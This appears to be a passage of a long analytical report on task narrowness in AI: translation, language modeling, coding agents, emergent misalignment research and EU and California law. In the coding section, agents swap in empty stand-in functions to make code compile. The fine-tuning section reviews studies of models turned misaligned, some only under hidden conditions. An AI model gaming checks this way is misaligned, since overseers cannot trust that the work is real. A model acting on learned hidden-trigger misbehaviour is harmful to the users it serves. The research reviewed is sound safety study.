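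Developers who want to avoid internal search would need to check whether some quick rule meets the objective on every instance. A small board, a short list of moves or a single goal doesn't guarantee that such a rule exists, and the answer can depend on how demanding the objective is. In Blocksworld, accepting plans up to twice the minimum length removes the need for search. No such easy compromise is available in chess, because nobody knows a simple rule that plays even moderately well.

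## Translation: a bounded task that uses broad knowledge

A translation system's input can be almost any text, whereas every chess position uses the same board and pieces. Developers can still score the translation without looking at what happens afterwards. Drexler uses translation to argue that an AI system can have extensive knowledge of the world but no aims in it.

### Broad knowledge, narrow objective

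Translation is episodic, meaning each job ends when the system returns its text. If training rewards both quality and efficiency, any computation that doesn't improve the translation lowers the score, however much the system knows about history, psychology or engineering. Drexler concludes that optimization would make even a system with superhuman knowledge focus on translating.

A Chinese headline in *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on translation models from the technology company Tencent, shows why broad knowledge is useful in translation. The headline begins with three characters that mean "summer", "rain" and "rain". An older model translated it as "The summer rains touched the hearts of countless Chinese people". But they are also a person's name, and the newer model correctly wrote that Xia Yuyu had moved countless people. The grammar allows both readings, so a translator has to know who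 Xia Yuyu is, or guess from clues such as the words "Sports Memories" at the end of the headline.

The limit on a translation system has to come from its objective rather than from restricting its knowledge, because subjects overlap. Drexler expects a module that translates chemistry textbooks to benefit from training on mathematics, and one that translates histories of chemistry to benefit from training on both chemistry and general history.

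The output format alone would not keep translation bounded. Suppose a company scores its translation system on whether the two sides of a negotiation sign a contract. The system still turns one text into another, but it may score better by translating "this offer is an insult" as "this offer needs some work". Drexler similarly contrasts translation with autonomous corporations that maximize profit without constraint, where the same broad understanding could create "enormous risks".

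Drexler expects many other tasks to resemble translation, including driving cars and engineering urban transport systems, but calls the full range of such tasks "an open question". Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) of Drexler's report gives two reasons for doubt. Some tasks, such as planning a defense against nuclear attack, have few past examples to train on. Thinking well may also involve pursuing goals along the way, as people do when they decide which books to read or whose advice to seek. Translation is an unusually favorable example because it largely avoids both problems, since developers have millions of translated sentences and the system usually receives the whole text at once.

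### A narrow objective can be imprecise

Translations can't be tested as simply right or wrong, as answers to a satisfiability problem can. Drexler points out that developers have never needed a formal definition of the task. They convey it through training examples, scoring methods and limits on resources.

People often disagree about which translations are good. Tencent asked ten professional annotators to score 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Professional human translations reached the top group there for only six of the 15 language pairs that included them.

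Since human scores are expensive, developers often train on scores from another model, and a system can learn to earn higher scores without translating better. Tencent's entry in the 2025 competition, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human judges usually placed it lower. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this may be because its training used similar automatic scores as a reward. Its objective was narrow but did not quite match what users of a translation system care about.

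### One task or thousands?

Each direction of translation could count as a separate task. Translating among 33 languages involves 33 × 32 = 1,056 directions, since English to Korean and Korean to English are different directions. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) presents translation systems for 1,600 languages, which would make about 2.6 million directions.

Drexler describes a Google model that handled 12 language pairs in both directions. It had 278 million parameters, no more than Google's model for a single pair, and performed "reasonably close" to the best single-pair models. Inside Google's multilingual systems, sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns of activity whatever the language. If a system translates through a shared representation of meaning, 33 languages require 66 conversions (33 in and 33 out) instead of 1,056 direct translations between pairs.

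This seems to pass Hernández-Orallo's test of whether tasks share a solution, although the extra language pairs slightly reduced quality. Drexler notes that later, larger multilingual models improved on the earlier single-pair results.

The sharing has limits, however. In the 2025 competition, Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 92.2 out of 100 for English to Serbian but only 1.7 for English to Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal. The best system scored 94.9 for Bhojpuri, so the text could be translated. Training that helps with some languages can also harm others. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation model from the AI company Cohere that got worse at several less common languages when its developers trained it on the judgments of another model, which was weak in those languages. The developers had to repair the damage with further training.

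Much of the method for translating therefore seems to be the same across languages, but a system still has to learn each language's words and grammar. Whether translation counts as one task or 1,056 depends on whether we count by the shared method or by what must be learned for each language.

### Putting the instruction in the input

Developers can specify the target language for a multilingual model by adding a phrase such as "Translate into Korean" to the input. Because the instruction is part of the input, a single task covers translation in every direction.

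The same method can merge tasks that have little in common. In *The Natural Language Decathlon* (2018), McCann, Keskar and colleagues recast ten language tasks as question answering, including translation, summarization and judging whether a review is positive. Each input contains a text and a question about it, which might be "What is the German translation?" or "What is the summary?" All ten tasks therefore share a single form of input and output.

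Translation competitions now use instructions this way too. WMT (2026) announced that each text in its test would come with additional instructions, and that ignoring them would count as an error. WMT considered instructions to use a formal voice, follow a glossary, and keep a web page's code intact, among others. Cohere's developers found that a model trained on one fixed instruction relied too heavily on the instruction's wording, so they wrote thousands of variations and translated them into every language the model supports.

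The number of tasks a system performs depends on the description, even when the system stays the same. This is a serious problem for any definition that calls a system narrow if it performs one task and general if it performs many. A developer can describe ten tasks as one by adding a question to each input, and a critic can split translation among 33 languages into 10,560 tasks by counting each direction in each of ten subjects, such as law, medicine and sport, as a separate task.

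Merging tasks changes some of the four measures but does not reduce the algorithm count. The merged task's inputs include all the original inputs plus the instructions, and its output format must accommodate every answer. If ten tasks require five different procedures, a program that reads the instruction and runs the right procedure still needs all five, just as SATzilla needs several solvers. The algorithm count is therefore a better guide to breadth than the number of tasks.

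### Next-word prediction

Next-word prediction is the most extreme form of this merging. A language model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each word (or part of a word) that could come next. If it assigns the actual next word a probability of p, its penalty is −log₂ p bits. The penalty is one bit for a probability of one half and ten bits for a probability of 1/1,024. Training minimizes the average penalty over a huge collection of text.

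The text often contains an instruction, so nobody has to add one. To predict the word after "The German word for dog is", the model has to translate. A text can also contain the moves of a chess game, a logical formula followed by its solution, or a list of flats and their rents. Next-word prediction therefore includes versions of all the tasks in the earlier sections.

Language modeling also requires more kinds of solution than translation does, even though the input to both can be any text. For example, a system can translate "17 times 24 is 408" into German without knowing how to multiply, because the answer is already in the sentence. To predict "408", a language model has to do the multiplication or have memorized the result. Similarly, being able to find the best chess move would help a model predict the next move in a grandmaster's game, but a system doesn't need that ability to translate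 a chess book.

How many of these procedures a model needs depends on how much error the tester tolerates. Suppose a collection of a million words contains 100 products like this one, and a model that can't multiply incurs an extra penalty of ten bits on each. This adds 0.001 bits to the average penalty per word. A tester who looks only at the average would hardly notice, but one who requires good predictions everywhere would conclude that the model had to learn multiplication.

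Under a definition that counts training tasks or objectives, a language model would be as narrow as a spelling checker, even though predicting text well can require the ability to multiply and play chess.

### Specialized and general translators

In 2019, Drexler could cite translation systems as separate products that only translated. By 2025, general language models often translated better. Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs that human judges evaluated in that year's competition. The table shows some of its scores for translation from English, alongside those of Shy-hunyuan-MT and professional human translations.

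| Target language | Gemini 2.5 Pro (general) | GPT-4.1 (general) | Shy-hunyuan-MT (translation) | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 83.8 | 84.0 | 88.2 | 82.1 |
| Czech | 88.7 | 80.8 | 87.1 | 84.5 |
| Russian | 83.4 | 76.2 | 80.2 | 70.5 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 68.0 | 63.2 | 87.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 60.6 | 77.0 | 3.2 | 78.5 |

Chinese and Egyptian Arabic were the two exceptions for Gemini. In Egyptian Arabic, many systems lost points because they tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect.

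Specialized models have since improved but have not regained a clear lead. *Hy-MT3* compares Tencent's 2026 translation model, Hy-MT3-30B-A3B, with general models and commercial translation services. The main score averages ratings from two judge models, and the second score comes from another model.

| System | Type | Main score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with reasoning | General | 94.09 | 82.68 |
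| GPT-6.1 Sol, with reasoning | General | 92.08 | 82.96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | General | 91.84 | 83.25 |
| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B | Translation | 88.50 | 81.87 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, without reasoning | General | 88.02 | 81.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, without reasoning | General | 84.27 | 78.98 |
| Microsoft Translator | Translation | 71.09 | 69.91 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both the top scorer and one of the two main judges, so its first place is doubtful. But all three general models with reasoning also rank above Tencent's on the second score. A model with reasoning writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which usually takes several times as much computation.

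The main advantage of Tencent's model is that it uses little computation. It beat every general model that ran without reasoning, including some that used more than 30 times as much computation. It also did well where translations must follow strict rules. In a human evaluation of video-game translation, which Tencent designed with one of its game teams, it made terminology errors in 0.08% of samples, compared with 0.54% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

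It scored slightly higher than Qwen3.8-Max on everyday texts, 91.30 to 90.94, but lower on texts that demand specialist knowledge, 88.93 to 92.30. Tencent suggests that larger models have more room to store facts about the world. This fits Drexler's expectation that better translation would require broader knowledge, but it also helps explain why general models became such strong competitors.

Cohere's results offer a closer test of specialization, because its translation model and its general model, Command A+, share a foundation. On the 2026 competition's texts, the translation model scored 83.6 and Command A+ scored 76.5, even though only Command A+ used reasoning. The commercial services DeepL and Google Translate scored 81.4 and 68.2. The translation model's extra training also added 15 languages, which may explain part of its gain over Command A+. On an older and easier test with a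 different scoring method, Command A+ scored slightly higher, 81.0 to 80.6. Cohere compared only models with fewer than a trillion parameters, so its results don't show whether specialization would also beat the largest general models.

Specialized translation systems are also becoming harder to distinguish from general models. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) presents its system as specialized for translation, although its developers built it from a general model with 14 billion parameters. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), which ranks the competition's entries automatically, lists Lumen among "strong general-purpose systems". Cohere also built its translation model from a general one, and its training included general instructions unrelated to translation. The best specialized translators are still separate products, but their developers often make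 them by adapting general models. In Tencent's comparison, general models that nobody had adapted for translation scored highest.

### Translation on the four measures

Translation and next-word prediction have similar inputs and bounded objectives, but differ in solution variety.

| Measure | Translation | Next-word prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Input domain | Broad: almost any text | Broad: almost any text |
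| Output format | Narrow: one text in a given language | Narrow: a probability for each possible next word |
| Objective | Narrow but imprecise: the quality of the translation | Narrow and exact: the probability of the actual next word |
| Policy count | Practically unlimited | Practically unlimited |
| Algorithm count | Uncertain, probably low | Very high, unless the tester tolerates rare failures |

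The policy counts treat a policy as a fixed answer to a particular text. For translation, the objective limits the answer more than the output format does. The format allows a long text that says almost anything, but the objective requires the translation to have the same meaning as the original.

The number of algorithms that translation requires is the least certain entry. Google's multilingual model suggests that one method can cover many languages, and a translator rarely has to solve the problems that a text describes. But some texts seem to require something like a search. A pun that depends on two English words sounding alike will usually fail in Korean, so the translator has to try other jokes until one fits. Reasoning also raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's main score by almost ten points. Cohere's model gained less, from 83.6 to 84.4, when it drafted a translation, marked the errors and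 corrected them. Translation may benefit from some internal search even when its objective covers only the text.

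## Coding: one output format for almost any task

A request for a program can demand almost any algorithm, because a programming language such as Python can express any procedure that a computer can carry out. For example, a client can ask a programmer for a program that solves a chess problem, while a translator can put the same problem into German without solving it. Coding still looks like a narrow task because it is one occupation, its output is text in a formal language, and developers can score that text by running it against tests, which gives a clearer objective than the quality of a translation.

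### Three requests

Suppose a coding system receives the three requests below. Each answer must be a single Python file, and the only objective is to pass the tests.

| Request | What a test provides | What counts as passing | A procedure that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a list | Numbers in random order | The same numbers in order | Insertion sort |
| Write a chess engine | A position where White can force checkmate in two moves | The right first move within a minute | Search through moves and replies |
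| Train a classifier | 1,000 labeled photos of cats and dogs, and 200 unlabeled ones | At least 180 correct labels | Gradient descent |

The sorting program needs only a few lines. The chess engine has to encode the rules and examine thousands of sequences of moves. The third program has to learn from the labeled photos how to tell cats from dogs. A sorting routine can help a chess engine examine promising moves first, but it cannot choose a move, and neither program helps to recognize a cat. In Hernández-Orallo's terms, none of the three tasks covers the others.

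The third program is also a base optimizer, because it selects the parameters of another model. In Drexler's scheme, the system that wrote it would be a service that develops other services. Limiting a system to coding therefore doesn't stop it from building new AI systems.

The tests affect how much variety the task has. If they always used the same three lists, a program could pass by storing three answers, without sorting anything. Developers can prevent this by testing each program on inputs that the coding system has not seen.

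It also matters whether we count the algorithms in the programs or the ones the coding system uses to write them. A system that plays chess badly can still write a chess engine by recalling a standard method from a textbook. In principle, one procedure could even handle every request by trying all possible programs, shortest first, stopping any that run too long, and returning the first that passes the tests. But this is far too slow in practice. The expression "sorted(x)", which sorts a list in Python, has only nine characters. With 95 possible characters, there are about 6 × 10¹⁷ strings of that length, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 20,000 years.

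A practical system needs better ways to find programs. It might use a different method for each kind of request, or one general cycle of drafting, testing and correcting. So it is uncertain how many algorithms the system itself needs, even though the programs it writes require a very large number.

### Porting Bun to Rust

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with access to a computer. It can read and edit files, run commands, and use the results to decide what to do next. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the creator of Bun, a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs, used agents to convert Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many common memory errors.

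Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, how to express Zig patterns in Rust. After a trial on three files, the agents converted all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the new version, two looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. Up to 64 agents worked at once. The first complete draft did not work, and after the code was reorganized, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The agents fixed those, then reduced the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days.

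The port passed the full test suite on every platform after 11 days. On one version of Linux, the suite contains 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. The computation cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model, but there is some outside evidence that the port is in use. Willison (2026) searched the installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, including files from Bun.

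Porting is closer to translation than the three requests above are. The Zig version already contained the algorithms, and the tests described most of the behavior Sumner wanted, so the project is weaker evidence about designing new software. But it still required agents to work on a package manager, a web server and parsers for several languages, and to diagnose thousands of different errors.

Much of the optimization also happened outside the model. Sumner's workflows ran a check, listed the errors, assigned them to agents and repeated the process. This loop is a search for a working program, and people can inspect its steps and its criterion. The port's success does not show whether the model also searches internally when it writes a function.

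### When the output can change the computer

The text of a sorting program has no effect until somebody runs it, but an agent also outputs commands, which the computer carries out during the job. Early in the Bun project, several agents working in the same folder interfered with one another by running commands that set aside, restored and discarded unfinished changes, so Sumner changed their instructions to forbid such commands.

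Running the tests also affected the machine. Some of Bun's tests start about 10,000 processes or write gigabytes of data. Sumner limited the memory and processing power the tests could use, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

Such effects can occur even when the objective does not include them. The objective becomes broader when the score depends on the computer's final state, because there may be several ways to reach that state. When Sumner asked for all parts of the program to compile, the agents replaced functions that contained errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but were useless. Sumner then told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed a long explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

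An agent that can edit files could pass a test suite by deleting the tests. Sumner, who checked by hand that the tests were running, reports that the agents didn't delete or skip any. Even so, the port introduced 19 known faults that the tests missed. One came from a line that both updated a list and checked the result. Zig runs such a line in every version of a program, but Rust leaves the equivalent line out of the version that users receive, so the list was no longer updated there.

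A coding job can still be bounded in Drexler's sense if it has a fixed budget, an isolated computer and a clear end, but coding doesn't guarantee these limits. If a company scored the agent on a website's sales over the next year, the objective would also cover customers' behavior.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Training a model on only one kind of coding can also change its behavior outside coding. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The users in the dataset did not ask for insecure code, and the answers contained no warning about it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the related coding tests were mostly about Python web applications.

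*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example of a program that should accept web addresses only from a company's own site, such as shop.mycompany.com. But the pattern it uses to check them contains a full stop that matches any character, so it also accepts evil-mycompany.com, a different site that an attacker could register.

In one control dataset, users asked for insecure code, and another paired the original requests with secure code. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Betley and colleagues proposed that insecure code has an innocent explanation when the user has asked for it, whereas supplying it without warning suggests bad intentions.

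The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to a press summary from Nature Asia. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a small set of open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Another model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. In the usual scheme, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence; the coherence threshold excludes nonsense. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model.

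The number of different examples also mattered. Models trained on only 500 showed little misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. This may be because a model can memorize a few hundred answers, much as the transformer in the regression experiment memorized a small number of functions. With 6,000 examples, a general tendency to give harmful answers may be easier to learn.

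### How well does the result replicate?

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four models, including GPT-4o. They asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had GPT-4o rate the answers. The table gives the average alignment scores, where higher is better.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
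|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Insecure code did more damage to all four models than secure code did. It caused no detectable loss on a test of general knowledge, so the models had not simply become less capable.

The effect is much weaker in some other settings. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* tested eight open models on 13 fine-tuning datasets. After fine-tuning on the insecure code, the models' average rate of misaligned answers to the same eight questions was 0.00. But their behavior did change on a larger set of tests. On discrimination, they moved an average of 18% of the way from their original rate to the worst possible rate. For example, a model that gave discriminatory answers 10% of the time before fine-tuning would do so about 26% of the time afterwards.

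The models also varied widely in how easily fine-tuning affected them. Average susceptibility across all datasets and behaviors was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Qwen3.8-27B's result may reflect the training method, which left some of the model's main components unchanged.

Studies report different misalignment rates partly because they score answers differently. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same answers with different judge models and cutoffs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but unusual data. It gave misaligned answers 5.88% of the time after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 4.52% after training on toilet humor and similar material. A rate of 5% is therefore weak evidence that harmful training content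 caused the misalignment.

The apparent speed of recovery can also depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then appeared to reverse the effect with only 40 examples of safe advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of this rapid recovery disappeared.

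### Why training finds a general solution

Training could have produced a model that wrote insecure code and behaved normally otherwise. The 6,000 examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code in reply to coding requests", and a general one, "give harmful answers to every request". Under the narrow rule, the model would keep its old behavior on other subjects, but training doesn't reward this because the dataset contains only coding requests.

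Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions using measures of efficiency and stability, and found the general solution much easier to reach, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). This resembles the compression argument of Hubinger and colleagues, in which training on a single maze might produce a general maze-solver. In both cases a narrow solution would fit the data, but training may favor a general one. The fine-tuned model, however, has generalized a harmful tendency rather than a search procedure.

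Turner, Soligo and colleagues had earlier shown that a very small change can make a model broadly misaligned. They used a rank-1 adapter, which changes a layer by adding the product of two lists of numbers. In a layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, training then adjusts 10,000 values instead of 25 million. A model can therefore become broadly misaligned without learning much that is new.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by changing the learning rate schedule while training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They found no run that fit the data at least as well as another but behaved clearly better on other subjects. The runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions with the same problem.

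A model does learn a narrower solution when the general one doesn't fit the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish, so the rule "always give harmful answers" didn't fit. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. But when someone mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The condition it had learned was broad enough to include fishing trips as well as fish recipes.

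Mixing ordinary conversations into the insecure-code dataset had a similar effect. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under standard testing, but 25.0% of the time when it was instructed to format its answers as Python text. With 20% insecure code, the rate under that instruction was still 22.3%. A developer who tested the model only in ordinary conversation would have missed the misalignment.

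Dubiński and colleagues also revised the result for one of the original controls, in which users request insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on this data behaved normally on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt resembled the teaching requests. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%. An innocent reason for the insecure code therefore reduces the effect but does not always remove it.

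### Persona, lost safety training or similarity?

Fine-tuning may produce the general solution by strengthening a harmful character that the model learned from its original training text (the persona account). It may also do so by eroding the model's earlier safety training, whatever the new data contain.

Some evidence supports erosion. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers written by people on a question-and-answer website. Even the highest-rated answers caused some broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated ones caused more. The unusual but harmless data used by Gupta and colleagues had a similar effect. Costa and Vicente found that secure code lowered Qwen3's score by 11 points. But secure code did not lower GPT-4.1's score, while insecure code lowered it by more than 50 points. Erosion from fine-tuning in general cannot explain that difference.

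Li and colleagues argue that the effect is an ordinary case of generalization from similar examples. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how close 822 test prompts were to the training data. Prompts closer to the training data tended to produce more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased. They selected the layer with the strongest correlation for each combination, which somewhat inflates the average, but many other layers showed the same pattern.

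They also found that changing only the format of the data, for example by turning bad medical advice into code, reduced the effect by an average of 52.5%. This fits their account, since the test questions look more like requests for advice than requests for code. They see their results as evidence against the persona account, partly because harmfulness did not follow the same pattern when they told a model to play an evil character. But the two accounts may be compatible, since fine-tuning could strengthen a harmful persona that appears more often on prompts similar to the training data.

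Under any of these explanations, the range of the misaligned behavior depends on abilities the model had before fine-tuning. The 6,000 examples contain code, but no political opinions or financial advice. A network trained only on those examples could not have answered the test questions. GPT-4o could already discuss these subjects, and fine-tuning changed what it said about them.

### Coding on each measure

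The table separates writing a program, working as an agent, and the fine-tuning dataset of Betley and colleagues.

| Measure | Writing a program | Coding agent | Insecure-code dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input domain | Broad: requests about almost any subject | Broad: requests, files and the results of commands | Narrow: mainly small Python tasks |
| Output format | Narrow: text in a programming language | Narrow in form, but includes commands that take effect | Narrow: Python code |
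| Objective | Narrow but imprecise: passing the tests | Can extend to files, machines and customers | Narrow: predicting the example answers |
| Policy count | Practically unlimited | Practically unlimited | Up to 6,000, one per request |
| Algorithm count | Very high for the programs, uncertain for the system | Very high for the programs, uncertain for the system | Much lower, since many of the programs are similar |

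The policy counts include each required program as a separate policy. Coding is reliably narrow only in its output format, which places almost no limit on what the programs can do.

To make a coding service narrow, developers would have to restrict the requests it accepts, for example to database queries for a single shop. They could also give the service read-only access to the database. These limits would narrow both the inputs and the variety of programs required. But a service built by fine-tuning a general model could still have abilities that the task never uses, and fine-tuning could change how the model behaves when a prompt brings out those abilities.

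## Legal definitions in the EU and California

The European Union and California both impose duties on developers of general AI models that they don't impose on developers of narrow ones. Their laws define the breadth of models rather than tasks, mainly by what a model can do, what it outputs and how much computation was used to train it.

### The EU test

The EU's AI Act requires companies that release "general-purpose AI models" to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 3(63) defines these as models that show "significant generality", are capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can form part of many different products. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release.

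The definition doesn't say how many tasks make a wide range, or when two tasks are distinct. This is a serious gap, since people can describe the same translation system as performing one task or thousands. The main official interpretation is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission decided that it could not list all the relevant tasks, so paragraph 17 gives two conditions that are easier to check:

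- Training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers.
- The model can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

A model that meets both is normally general-purpose. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

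Training a standard language model takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. This formula appears in BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento. A model with one billion parameters therefore reaches 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with ten billion parameters after about 1.7 trillion.

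The formula measures how much training a model received, but not how varied that training was. Training on 17 trillion tokens of court transcripts takes as much computation as training on as many tokens from all over the internet. The Commission accepts that compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It changed the threshold to 10²³ after a public consultation, not by finding the point where models become general. It made the change because the models below 10²³ in its list of examples were academic or non-profit research projects, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

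The Commission explains the condition about outputs in paragraph 19. A model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission believes no other kind of output allows such a wide range of capabilities. It expects image and video models to have a narrower range, but includes them because they can produce many kinds of pictures.

However, a model can output text and still perform only one kind of task. Under paragraph 20, a model that meets both conditions is therefore not general-purpose if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. A model that fails the conditions can also be general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission expects both situations to be exceptional.

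### The Commission's examples

The Commission illustrates the test with several models that each used 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold.

| What the model does | Meets the two conditions? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Generates text after training on a broad range of text | Yes | Probably |
| Transcribes speech | Yes, it outputs text | No |
| Increases the resolution of images | Yes, according to the Commission | No |
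| Generates music from prompts and lyrics | Yes, the singing counts as speech | No |
| Plays chess or video games | No | No |
| Models weather or physical systems | No | No |

The answers in the last column depend on the assumption that each specialized model can do nothing else. The two conditions alone would misclassify the transcription, image and music models, and the override corrects this. The image example is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 17, which covers images generated from text, because a model that sharpens a photograph starts from another image. The result is the same either way, because the model is too specialized.

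The Commission seems to judge whether a set of tasks is narrow by how many broad kinds of activity it covers. It treats "playing chess or video games" as narrow, although video games include racing, puzzles and war simulations. It also treats modeling "physical systems" as narrow, although these could include rivers and jet engines. Two problems can therefore belong to the same narrow set even if their solutions have little in common.

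The Act can still apply to models outside the definition, because other parts of it cover particular uses, however narrow the system. For example, it bans AI systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

Later changes left the test in place. The Commission formally adopted the guidelines in November 2025, and BioDiritto reports that the adopted version has the same two conditions and override. In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Article 3(63) is unchanged in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

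### Translation, code and tables

The Commission's examples don't include models for translation, code or tables. The classifications below are an interpretation of its test, not official decisions, and they assume that each model used 10²⁴ operations.

**A translation model** outputs text, so it meets both conditions. If it can only translate, it is probably not general-purpose, because translation resembles transcription in turning language from one form into another. The number of languages probably makes no difference if the Commission counts kinds of activity.

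But developers often make translation models by adapting general ones, and the override depends on what a model can do rather than what it is sold for. A translation model that can still summarize contracts and answer medical questions is probably general-purpose. If the same company made the general model and the translation model, the Commission would generally treat the translation model as a later stage of the general one.

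A company that adapts another company's general model usually takes on the developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. Compute is a weak proxy here too. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it, which would have taken only a tiny fraction of the original compute.

**A code-only model** also meets both conditions, because the Commission states in a footnote that text includes code. The override is harder to apply, because programming is one kind of activity, which suggests that the model is narrow, but users could ask it for a sorting program, a chess engine or an image classifier, which look like distinct tasks by ordinary standards. The model is probably general-purpose, especially if it can also explain its programs in plain language, but this is the least certain of the three classifications.

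**A model for tables**, such as TabPFN, probably falls outside the definition, even though its policy count is practically unlimited. It outputs a number or a category, so it fails the condition about outputs. It could still count as general-purpose under the override, since the tables can be about almost any subject. But if modeling any physical system is a narrow set of tasks, filling in a table's missing values probably is too.

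### California's foundation models

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to the developers of the largest "foundation models". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines a foundation model as a model with three properties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, lists the same three. Each property roughly matches one of the measures of a narrow task.

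| Part of the definition | Closest measure | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Trained on a broad data set" | Input domain | Concerns the training data, not the inputs that users supply |
| "Designed for generality of output" | Output format | Could mean many formats, or many kinds of content in one format |
| "Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" | Solution variety | Concerns the range of tasks, not the number of procedures they need |

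No part of the definition concerns the model's objective, so a model trained only to predict text and a model trained to increase a company's profits could both qualify.

The word "designed" in California's definition makes the developer's intentions relevant, whereas the EU definition depends on what the model can do. California's "adaptable" is also broader than the EU's "capable". Suppose a company fine-tunes a general model until it can only translate. If a little more training would restore its other abilities, the model is still adaptable to many tasks, although it can't currently perform them. But a court might decide that the translation model wasn't designed for generality of output.

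These questions will rarely matter in practice, because the law's duties apply only to developers of "frontier models", which are foundation models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning. That threshold is 1,000 times the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, and ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and adds further duties. An earlier version of the bill also covered smaller foundation models, but legislators removed them to meet objections, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

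A model that is not a foundation model is exempt, however much computation it used. For example, a weather model that used 10²⁷ operations would be exempt if it could only forecast the weather.

### Testing generality directly

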